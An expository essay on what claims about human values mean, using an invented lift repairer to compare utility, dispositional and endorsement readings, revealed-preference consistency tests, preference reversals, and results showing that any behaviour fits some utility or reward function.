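# Human values as behavioural invariants, and the problem of contrived counterexamples

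## What it means to say that a person values something

A *value claim* is a statement that a person, or people in general, value something. For example, an employer might write that a candidate values honesty, or a psychologist might write that human beings are curious and do not like to harm each other. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about what would make such a claim true. Some look for a set of numbers that the person's choices maximise. Others look for a pattern in her behaviour that persists while her circumstances change, but for almost any pattern somebody can invent a situation that breaks it. It is then unclear whether the person lacked the value all along or the situation was too strange to count.

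Ruth, an invented example, repairs lifts. She carries wasps out of the house in a glass. She checks twice that nobody is at the bottom of a shaft before lowering anything into it, and when an apprentice botches a job, she waits until the others have gone before telling him. She also takes things apart. She has asked a bus driver how the doors detect a trapped arm, and she spent most of one holiday working out why the hotel's hot tap ran cold first. Her friends say that she values not hurting others and that she values understanding how things work. Each of these value claims could mean at least three different things.

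### Three readings

They could be talking about all her choices taken together. A *utility function* assigns numbers to options such that Ruth always chooses an available option with the highest number. When an option's outcome is uncertain, its number is its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's number multiplied by its probability. Suppose that reaching a job on time is worth 10 to her, reaching it late is worth 0, and hitting a cyclist on the way is worth −5,000. Driving fast gets her there on time but carries a 1% chance of hitting a cyclist, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−5,000) = −40.1. Driving slowly makes her late for certain, so its expected utility is 0, and she therefore drives slowly.

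On this utility reading, "Ruth values not hurting people" means that, other things being equal, an option in which somebody gets hurt has a lower utility for her than one in which nobody does. In this consequentialist sense of "value", having values means ranking outcomes and choosing actions for the outcomes they bring about. Using the word this way doesn't commit anyone to consequentialism as a moral theory. Ruth's utilities can be derived from her choices alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) credits decision theorists with showing that, given enough facts about which of two things a minimally rational person prefers, one can derive how much she prefers it. "Minimally rational" here means satisfying a list of axioms, which real choices may or may not do.

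Ruth's friends may be making the less ambitious claim that a pattern in her behaviour would persist across a range of conditions. This invariant reading relies on the idea of a *disposition*, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way when certain conditions occur. Sugar has a disposition to dissolve, which shows only when someone puts it in water. In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) describe a view they call the surface-account, on which to value something is to have enough of the dispositions characteristic of valuing it. They count feelings and deliberation as well as outward acts. For Ruth, that would include wincing when a colleague traps a finger, and treating "someone might get hurt" as a reason when she plans a job. She can lack one of these dispositions, or have several of them only weakly, and still have the value. She also doesn't need to be consistent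 about everything else. Her care around other people could stay steady even if no utility function fits her choices of restaurant.

Or the friends may mean that Ruth endorses not hurting people, or cares about it, whatever she does on a given day. Caring and endorsing are closely related but separable, since someone can care about her brother and wish that she did not. On the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to care about someone is to be motivated to act for that person's welfare for its own sake, to notice how the person is faring, and to have the fitting emotions, such as fear when things go badly and relief when they turn out well. Endorsing is more like supporting a principle or an aim. According to Metapsychology's review of the philosopher Gary Watson's *Agency and Answerability*, Watson distinguishes both from motives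 that move us whether or not we care or approve, and holds that the three can conflict.

### Wanting something without valuing it

The endorsement reading exists because people sometimes act on desires they disown. On the most widely held theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. An addict who crosses town every evening for a drug desires it in this sense, but he may not value it.

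The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard example in 1971, and course notes from Pomona College define his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it. When the craving overcomes him, he can say with some justification that the force moving him is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same sort of craving but never considers whether he wants to have it.

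David Lewis used this hierarchy of desires to define valuing in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Smith and Johnston. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. The unwilling addict desires the drug but does not desire to desire it, so he does not value it. The definition also implies that a person can value something he does not desire, which some will find odd. Suppose that Ruth's apprentice finds machinery dull and wishes, for no further reason, that it fascinated him. On Lewis's account he values understanding machines, although he never asks how anything works and Ruth's friends would dismiss the suggestion.

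The phrase "for no further reason" matters in that example. Frankfurt describes a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them better. He desires to desire the drug, but it would be silly to conclude that he values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis requires the second-order desire to be intrinsic, meaning held at least partly for its own sake. This excludes the doctor, who wants the craving only as a means. But it may exclude much more, because many second-order desires look like means to something else. If Ruth wants to go on wanting not to hurt people only because callous people end up lonely, she does not meet Lewis's condition either.

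A deeper worry is why the second-order desire should settle what Ruth values. It is one more desire, and she might be ashamed of it too. The Pomona College notes raise the question of why anyone should stop at the second order and not go on to the third or fourth. Watson's own answer was to appeal to judgement. As Jahn and Beck quote him, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good and defensible life. That avoids the regress of desires, but it gives a lot of authority to what people say about themselves when they are calm and honest with themselves.

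The addict is also a problem for the other two readings. A utility function inferred only from his choices between the drug and abstinence will rank the drug higher. Watson objected to this inference in *Free Agency* (1975), arguing that what a person most wants may not be what finally moves him to act, so how strongly a desire moves him cannot be the only measure of how much he wants its object. The invariant reading has the same problem if the pattern is just "takes the drug", since that may be his most stable behaviour, the same in company and alone, in good weeks and bad.

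A defender of the invariant reading should reply that this pattern is too narrow. The unwilling addict may also have dispositions that a wanton lacks, such as throwing his supply away, signing up at clinics and feeling disgust afterwards. Jahn and Beck point out that theories like Lewis's can in principle take the same form, because if a desire is a bundle of dispositions, so is a desire to desire. This seems right, and it means that someone who watches for long enough may be able to detect endorsement. But it does not rescue the simpler idea that a person values whatever she does most reliably.

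People can also value something without wanting it. In Smith and colleagues' symposium, Michael Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker on tiredness, illness and despair, which can leave someone seeing all the good there is to do but lacking the will to do any of it. Smith concludes that a person who judges an act desirable either has some motive to do it or is irrational, and he counts interference from states like despair as a failure of rationality. So the link between judging and wanting normally holds but can fail in such states. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his paper, instead uses conditions to define what it is for a thing to *be* a value. He says that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. So although his theory starts from an attitude, it also has to specify conditions, and he lists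 "which conditions are ideal?" among the questions it has to answer.

### Regularity, invariant and range

Ruth is fifty-three and has never injured a stranger. This is a *behavioural regularity*, a pattern in what someone has been observed to do, which leaves open what they would do in untested conditions. Her neighbour Colm has the same record, but he holds back because he is afraid of the police. He would hit the man who parks across his drive if he were sure of getting away with it. Despite their identical records, most people would say that only Ruth values not hurting others.

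Ruth and Colm differ in how they would behave in circumstances that have not come up. A *behavioural invariant* is a pattern that would persist across a stated *range*, the set of conditions over which someone claims that it holds. Ruth's restraint, unlike Colm's, would persist if the police were removed. Her friends have never seen her in a town without police, so they go beyond their evidence, as people ordinarily do, when they say that she values not hurting people. In *Human wanting*, an essay written with artificial minds in view, tsvibt (2023) makes the related point that the everyday concept of wanting brings with it further claims that are dubious even when applied to humans.

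A claim about Ruth's restraint needs to state the range of conditions it covers. Without a range, it says that her restraint would persist whatever happened, which is false of everyone. Under the wrong anaesthetic, she might hit a nurse as she woke. Similarly, sugar does not dissolve in water that is already saturated with it, but nobody concludes that sugar is insoluble. If the range includes only the conditions Ruth has actually met, the claim is safe, but it only restates the regularity in her behaviour and no longer distinguishes her from Colm. Any claim worth making about her covers a range between these two. Until the speakers specify that range, one friend can assert the claim and another deny it without disagreeing about anything Ruth would do.

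In an example from Jahn and Beck, whether a person values something depends entirely on the range of conditions the claim is meant to cover. Barak is a devoted partner to Abby for years. Then his life gradually goes wrong, and he sinks into a serious depression in which he makes no effort over their quarrels, hardly reacts to her good or bad news and gives her needs no special weight. Asked whether he values the partnership, he sincerely says yes. On the surface-account he does not, because he has lost nearly all the relevant dispositions. One could object that he still has these dispositions and the depression only blocks his responses. Jahn and Beck answer by separating two dispositions: to give special weight to Abby's needs, and to give them special weight *while not depressed*. Barak has lost the first and may still have the second. They concede that people who accept the surface-account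 can disagree about which of these valuing a partnership requires. In terms of range, everyone agrees about what Barak does, and the open question is whether a claim about what he values is meant to cover his months of depression.

An invariant must also allow for smaller fluctuations in a person's readiness to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may be more ready to act for a child's benefit when he is in a good mood and less ready when he is sleepy, although it seems unlikely that the child's welfare matters less to him when he is sleepy. An invariant can allow for this if it describes what a person is *likely* to do. A careful version of the claim about Ruth might be that when she is awake, in her right mind, aware of what she is doing and not under attack, she will very probably avoid hurting a stranger. People don't normally talk this way, but this version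 gives a critic something definite to test, which the shorter one does not.

### The room with the button

Ruth's friends say, plausibly, that she would never hurt a stranger. But she could be locked in a room where a machine gives her a painful electric jolt every ten seconds. She knows that if she presses a button on the wall, the jolts will go instead to a man next door whom she has never met. Her friends admit that she would probably press it after holding out for six hours, or 2,160 jolts.

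The room is a *contrived condition*, a situation that is rare, artificial or built to make a generalisation fail. This one is all three. It certainly shows that the word "never" is wrong. Its effect on the claim that Ruth values not hurting people is much less clear, and people are tempted to give one of two quick answers.

One possible conclusion is that she has no such value, and the room has revealed this. That could be correct, since a single odd condition was enough to distinguish her from Colm, but it does not follow from the story alone. On the utility reading, she could assign a very large negative number to hurting a stranger and still press the button, if the pain to come counts for more. The six hours look like evidence that the number is large. On the endorsement reading, she may be like the unwilling addict, acting on a desire she desperately wishes she did not have. On the invariant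 reading, whether she has the value depends on whether the range of conditions included rooms like this one. Pressing the button shows that she lacks the value only if a real value never gives way. By that standard, it is doubtful that anyone values anything, because a suitably nasty room can probably be designed for each of us.

It is also too quick to dismiss the case on the grounds that nobody will ever lock Ruth in such a room. A fire in a crowded stairwell is rare too, and her friends would very much like to know whether she would trample a stranger to escape one. Jahn and Beck report that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends a dispositional account of belief, wants a concept we can use to tell "how people will act when it matters", with no room for spurious excuses. The same demand is reasonable for values, and it often concerns unusual moments. Dismissing cases also creates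 a logical problem. If the friends may exclude any condition once they have seen Ruth fail in it, their claim becomes that she never hurts a stranger except when she does, which is also true of a murderer. Anyone who wants to exclude the room but not the stairwell has to identify a difference between them that does not depend on how Ruth behaves in each.

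## Testing whether choices fit a utility function

The utility reading of a value claim is the easiest to test, because economists know exactly which patterns of choice no utility function can fit. Most people make choices that come fairly close to fitting one when they answer one kind of question in one sitting, but they do much worse when asked about the same preference in a different way.

### What the axioms require

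Ruth's −5,000 for hitting a cyclist may look like a number from nowhere. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover such numbers from a person's preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. Her preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness:* given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. She never finds them impossible to compare.
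- *Transitivity:* if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity:* if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
- *Independence:* if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same goes for any other odds.

If Ruth satisfies all four, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Her utilities of 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once they are set, her preferences determine all her other utilities. If she is indifferent between driving slowly and driving fast with a 1 in 501 risk of hitting a cyclist, then hitting one must have a utility of −5,000, since (500/501) × 10 + (1/501) × (−5,000) = 0.

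So the −5,000 records how much risk she would take to be punctual. It doesn't measure how terrible she would feel, and comparing it with a number for Colm would be meaningless, because his zero and his unit are arbitrary too. The theorem also puts no limit on what she ranks highly, so a sadist can satisfy all four axioms.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not show that any actual person satisfies their axioms. Ruth would violate the continuity axiom if she refused to accept any risk of hurting someone, however small, in order to be on time. She would then have to stop driving to work, because driving always carries some risk of hurting someone, even though her refusal sounds admirable.

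The axiom people most famously break is independence. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a version of the economist Maurice Allais's problem, in which people make two choices. The first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, each with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

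No utilities fit that pair of choices. Let winning nothing have utility 0, $500,000 have utility *u*, and $2,500,000 have utility *v*. Taking the certain money means *u* > 0.10*v* + 0.89*u*, or 0.11*u* > 0.10*v*. Taking the 10% chance of the larger prize means 0.10*v* > 0.11*u*, which contradicts the first inequality. Yet people who choose this way don't seem obviously foolish. They care about certainty in a way that the axiom rules out.

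### From purchases to a utility function

Most records of people's choices are records of purchases, and economists have a weaker test for these that doesn't involve probabilities. Suppose a woman buys only bread rolls and apples, and write (2, 4) for two rolls and four apples. On Monday a roll costs 1 and an apple costs 2. On Tuesday a roll costs 2 and an apple costs 1.

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | She buys |
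|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

On Monday she paid 10 for (2, 4) when she could have had (4, 2) for 8, so she apparently prefers (2, 4). On Tuesday she paid 10 for (4, 2) when she could have had (2, 4) for 8. If she always prefers more food to less, no utility function can fit both choices, because (2, 4) would need a higher utility than (4, 2) and also a lower one.

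The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids contradictions like this one, including those that run through a longer chain of purchases. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over every bundle that cost no more at the time. GARP requires that if a chain of such preferences leads from bundle X to bundle Y, the shopper never buys Y when X is cheaper.

Anyone maximising a well-behaved utility function will obey GARP, since a violation would give some bundle a higher utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some well-behaved utility function fits all of them. "Well-behaved" has to include "more is better", because a function that gives every bundle the same number fits any purchases (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

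GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also proposed a way to measure how bad a failure is. Under his method, a purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that cost no more than a chosen fraction of what the shopper spent. His *critical cost efficiency index* is the largest fraction that removes every contradiction. For the woman with the rolls and apples, a fraction of 90% puts the cut-off at 9. The bundle she turned down cost 8 each day, so the contradiction remains. At 80%, the cut-off is exactly 8, and each purchase shows only that she likes what she bought at least as much as the alternative. She could be indifferent between the two, so the contradiction disappears and her index is 0.8.

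She has, in a sense, wasted a fifth of her money. A trader could buy (4, 2) for 8 on Monday and (2, 4) for 8 on Tuesday, and sell her each bundle for 10 on the other day. He would make a total profit of 4 if the food didn't spoil.

She buys more of whichever food is more expensive, so she may take a high price as a sign of quality. If so, Monday's apples and Tuesday's apples are different goods to her, and she hasn't contradicted herself. Whether two choices conflict depends on which differences between the situations the observer decides to ignore.

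### How close people come

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested how closely ordinary people's choices fit a utility function. Their participants were 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 online rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, as prices do. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid one euro for every four points, up to a maximum of €25.

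The average efficiency index was 0.881, which means that Choi and colleagues had to shrink the average person's budgets by about 12% to remove the contradictions. Even random choices don't always conflict badly, so for comparison they simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. In the real sample, 22.8% had no contradictions and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested for counting someone as near enough to a utility maximiser. An earlier group of 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 over 50 rounds.

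These are respectable scores, but a high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Someone who puts every point into the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, scores a perfect 1 but passes up easy winnings, because blue is often more expensive and no likelier to pay out. Twenty-nine people did almost exactly this. To detect such favouritism, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the two accounts were swapped. The average score then fell to 0.733.

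They read the index as a measure of how well people make decisions. When the person who handled a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, and this association barely changed after controlling for other likely influences. A newer experiment supports that reading. Kim, Choi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that a year of financial support for girls' secondary schooling in Malawi raised the girls' consistency scores four years later. If schooling can raise these scores, the index at least partly measures a skill, which a person may lack without lacking any particular value.

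### When the question changes the answer

The Dutch participants answered the same kind of question 25 times. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found much larger inconsistencies by asking two different kinds of question. One of their bets gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. People often took the safer bet when asked to choose between them, but set a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each.

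Of the 173 people in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Such a *preference reversal* is a contradiction, because someone who values the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $4 should not prefer the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it.

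Wording can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler that Infante and colleagues describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups could end up with either a mug or cash, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

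Researchers have found gaps like this many times, though not under all procedures. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between buyers and sellers of mugs disappeared when they gave people training, paid practice and anonymity. In 2011, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated their procedure and again found no significant gap for mugs, but they did find one for lottery tickets. Confusion about the task may therefore explain some of the original effect, but probably not all such effects.

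Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec published the most awkward result for the utility reading in 2003. They asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, and to say whether they would pay that much for items such as a wireless keyboard or a bottle of wine. The students then stated the most they would pay for each item. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Yet nearly all the students priced the keyboard above a trackball, and the better-rated wine above the lesser one.

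Ariely and his colleagues called this *coherent arbitrariness*. Something irrelevant sets the level of people's valuations, but the valuations are still sensible relative to one another. The usual size of the effect is uncertain, since Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects in similar experiments. But it shows a limit of the efficiency index. A student with high digits and a student with low ones could both score close to 1 in the same session, even though their utility functions depended a good deal on their social security numbers.

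### Mistakes, or preferences made on the spot

On one interpretation of these results, people have stable preferences but make mistakes in acting on them. Sometimes this is clearly right. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a game in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds know the rule but often point at the tray with five treats and get the tray with two. A utility function fitted to their pointing would wrongly imply that they prefer fewer treats.

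Lichtenstein and Slovic came to favour another interpretation, that people construct their preferences when asked for them. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, endorse a version of this. On their account, people work out a choice from the options in front of them rather than consulting a stored value. Their behaviour can still be regular, because the process may keep reaching the same answer.

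Random slips can't explain the reversals, because they mostly go in one direction. Someone who believes in stable preferences can reply that the slips are biased, as the children's are, but then needs a way to tell which answer was the mistake. This is easy for the treats, but for the mug it is hard to say whether $7.12 was too high, $3.12 was too low, or both.

Some economists nevertheless try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned perfectly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification". Infante and colleagues object that it treats a human being as an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell. All the psychology and all the errors are attributed to the shell, and nobody explains how the inner agent comes to have complete and consistent preferences.

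Infante and colleagues make the objection with a character called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominent on the counter. Purifying Joe's preferences means asking what he would choose with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. They call this improved Joe "SuperReasoner". He knows everything about how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle which is better for him overall, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Giving in to that feeling violates no principle of sound reasoning. So even SuperReasoner might choose cake on one day and fruit on another, and Joe would have no hidden preference to recover.

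The statistician Leonard Savage defended the axioms, but he first answered Allais's problem in a way they forbid. He then imagined the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he ignored them and asked whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed his other answer to match and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had merely consulted his feelings about a further gamble and decided to trust those. Someone else could reflect just as carefully and decide differently.

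Not everyone who purifies preferences accepts the charge. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to Hausman, that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing, roughly, how someone reasons (procedural rationality) from whether her attitudes fit together (structural rationality). It seems an economist can then ask which changes would make Joe's preferences fit together without supposing that a perfect reasoner lives inside him. This doesn't obviously help with Joe's choice of cake, though, because his attitudes would fit together just as well if he always took the fruit.

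The objection therefore seems strongest where nothing besides the person's choices could settle which choice was wrong. We can safely call a choice a mistake when there is an independent standard to judge it by. For example, a customer makes a mistake if she pays more than she needs to for identical electricity, and so does Ruth if she lowers a lift onto somebody she failed to see.

### Whether the brain computes values

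Many neuroscientists think the brain attaches a value to each option before choosing. If so, researchers could look for these values directly, which might make the dispute easier to resolve. Neuroscientists point especially to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes where many neurons fire more for options that an animal prefers. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which surveys this research, describes an experiment in which activity at the front of the brain tracked people's rate of exchange between money and attractive faces. This suggests that the brain can compare very different goods in a common currency.

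Hayden and Niv are unpersuaded. They argue that almost anything that affects choice, including attention and the vigour of a movement, will correlate with value, and they point out that the signals often depend on what else is available. In an early study of monkeys, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. That looks more like the result of a comparison than like the values being compared.

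They themselves propose that people and animals mostly learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, a learner can end up always taking the third action and retain no information about the others. This would explain an odd result from an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options was more often rewarding and, separately, which of two others was less often punishing. They then chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. They tended to take the punishing option, which had been the right choice in its own pair, although the rewarding option was clearly worth more.

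On the other side, *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments as showing that the values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally linked to choices. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or silencing the same region has given conflicting results. Hayden and Niv suggested a stricter test. If the neurons encode value on a single scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had tried it.

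The utility reading is a claim about choices, so it doesn't depend on whether Ruth has a stored value for other people's safety. The economist Milton Friedman compared such claims to saying that an expert billiards player makes shots *as if* he knew geometry. Whether Ruth has the stored value matters more for prediction. If she does, she can apply it to a choice unlike any she has faced. If she has only learned what to do in lift shafts and on roads, her choices there could fit a utility function perfectly, yet her friends could learn little from them about what she would do elsewhere.

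### From small purchases to kindness

Participants in the Dutch experiment divided points between two accounts of their own, so a high score there is compatible with any attitude to other people. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller applied the same kind of test to giving. They had people divide money between themselves and an anonymous stranger, and varied how much it cost to give. They reported that over 98% of their subjects made choices consistent with maximising a utility function, and that only about a quarter were simply selfish.

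This is better evidence about kindness than choices between rolls and apples, because it shows that people can trade their own money against a stranger's in an orderly way as the price of giving changes. But the sums were small, and everyone faced the same kind of question in a single session. The result can't show that the same people would give as much next month, or if the experimenters had described the money differently.

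A poor score on small purchases is also only weak evidence against someone's kindness. Suppose Ruth shops like the woman with the rolls and apples, and her preferences about cyclists are just as unsteady. The value she gives to hitting a cyclist, −5,000, might be −4,000 on one day and −6,000 on another. She would still drive slowly on both days when driving fast carries a 1% risk of hitting someone. She would do so as long as the value stayed below −990, the point at which the two options are equal (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 990 = 0). Her behaviour would become erratic only at much smaller risks, around 1 in 500, where the two options are nearly equal.

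A strong value can therefore show up reliably in the choices of someone with quite disorderly preferences. The disorder matters when a small kindness competes with a small inconvenience, such as when she is already late and has to decide whether to let one more car out of a side road. She may have no settled preference in that case, and her choice could depend on how the driver looks at her.

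## Why a utility function that fits may say little

Suppose somebody followed Ruth for her whole life and found a utility function that every one of her choices maximised. We might still learn nothing about what she values, because we can construct such a function for anybody, whatever they do.

### A function for any behaviour

The tests in the last section could catch people out only because they restricted what the numbers could attach to. An apple counted as the same thing on Monday and on Tuesday. The recipe drops that restriction and lets utility attach to whole histories, meaning complete courses of events that include everything Ruth does. It has three steps:

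1. Write down what Ruth would do in every situation she could get into, given everything that had happened to her up to then.
2. Consider every life she could lead. Give a life the number 1 if she acts as the list describes at every moment, and 0 if she departs from it anywhere.
3. Compare her options. If she acts as she in fact would, she gets 1 for certain. If she does anything else, she gets 0.

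So Ruth maximises this function, and Colm maximises one built the same way. So does someone whose answers to Allais's problem break the independence axiom, because the recipe assigns a 1 to having made exactly those choices, rather than assigning numbers to sums of money. It also works for a stone rolling downhill, if we are a little loose about what counts as an act.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, is one of several people who have made this argument. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his version, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising some utility function does not show that a person has a goal. The comment grants that this is technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

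A reply published by AI Impacts suggests that such a connection might exist once we hold fixed the preferences and beliefs a person actually has, because consistency then constrains what she does. If we already know that Ruth cares about little besides cyclists and punctuality, it would be a mistake for her to drive fast in fog and slowly on a clear road. This is right, but it doesn't help her friends much, because they were trying to find out what she cares about.

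Requiring utility to depend only on final outcomes, and not on history, would be too strict because such a function could not represent honesty. Ruth could end up £60 richer and a stranger £60 poorer because he lost a fair bet to her, or because she kept his wallet. If utility depends only on who has what at the end, it is the same in both cases. To represent honesty, a utility function must depend to some extent on how the outcome came about, but if it can depend on any detail of history, it can represent anyone's behaviour.

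### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one apple, but takes that apple when the basket also holds a second. Adding the second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing, so no utility function over "nothing", "this apple" and "that apple" fits both choices. Nobody would think there was anything wrong with her, yet her choices violate most of the consistency conditions that economists use.

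Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In another of his cases, a man would rather have tea with a distant acquaintance than go home. But when the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, he goes home, because he has learned something about his host from the extra option.

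We can make the guest's choices consistent by describing the options more finely. Taking the last apple is different from taking an apple and leaving one, so she is comparing different things on the two occasions and has not contradicted herself. But the same method would make any inconsistent shopper consistent, since no two purchases happen on the same day in the same mood. If we keep adding such distinctions, we can fit a utility function to any behaviour.

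The philosopher John Broome proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple is rude, so the guest may distinguish it from the others. A difference in the day of the week normally wouldn't justify a preference. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. His preferences are circular unless that difference can justify a preference, and someone has to judge whether it can, because his choices alone don't settle the question.

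Broome used this to argue against a view he called moderate Humeanism, which holds that reason can criticise a combination of preferences but never a single one. If reason sometimes requires indifference between two outcomes, it can criticise a single preference. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the person choosing, so the theory cannot be used to judge whether that description is legitimate.

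If Ruth's friends follow Broome, they have to ask what it is reasonable to care about. If they side with the Humean, they need to find out what Ruth herself treats as relevant, which looks easier. They could ask her, or put out a bowl with two apples in it. In both cases they need more than a list of what she took.

### Three explanations of a returned wallet

Even if everyone agrees on how to describe the options, a person's choices can still fit opposite accounts of what they want. Ruth finds a wallet on the bus with £60 and a driving licence inside, and she takes it to the owner's house. Suppose her only options were to return it or keep it.

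In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treated a person's behaviour as the product of two parts. One is a *reward function*, which gives a number to each act in each situation and does much the same job as a utility function. The other is a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. All of the person's skill, bias and confusion belongs to the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts from it. For the wallet, at least three pairs fit:

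| What the planner does | Reward for returning | Reward for keeping | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the act with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Returns it |
| Picks the act with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Returns it |
| Returns wallets whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Returns it |

In the top row, Ruth wants to return the wallet and is rational. In the middle row, she wants to keep it and is perfectly anti-rational. In the bottom row, she wants nothing, and the zeros could be any other numbers, because the planner ignores them. It follows almost immediately that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that function, which is Mindermann and Armstrong's basic theorem.

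The middle row sounds absurd, but similar explanations are more plausible. Perhaps Ruth would love to have the £60, but an exaggerated fear of being found out makes her hand in everything, even when nobody could know. People do explain each other's good behaviour this way.

Watching Ruth for longer would not help, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. This problem is therefore different from distinguishing Ruth from Colm, which an observer could do by taking away the police. In all three rows, Ruth would return a wallet in an empty street, but the rows differ on whether she would be getting what she wanted.

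This matters to anyone who wants to help her. If a friend believed the middle row, they would hide the driving licence so that she could keep the money. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that someone who guesses another person's reward function without any assumptions about that person's planner, and acts on the guess, can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

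*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different one. The switch could coerce the agent into acting against its wishes, release it from tiresome obligations, or change what it enjoys. Everyday behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that Colm is courteous when sober and rude after four pints. Drink may have overridden his wish to be courteous, freed him from having to pretend, or changed his tastes for the evening, and his behaviour fits all three explanations.

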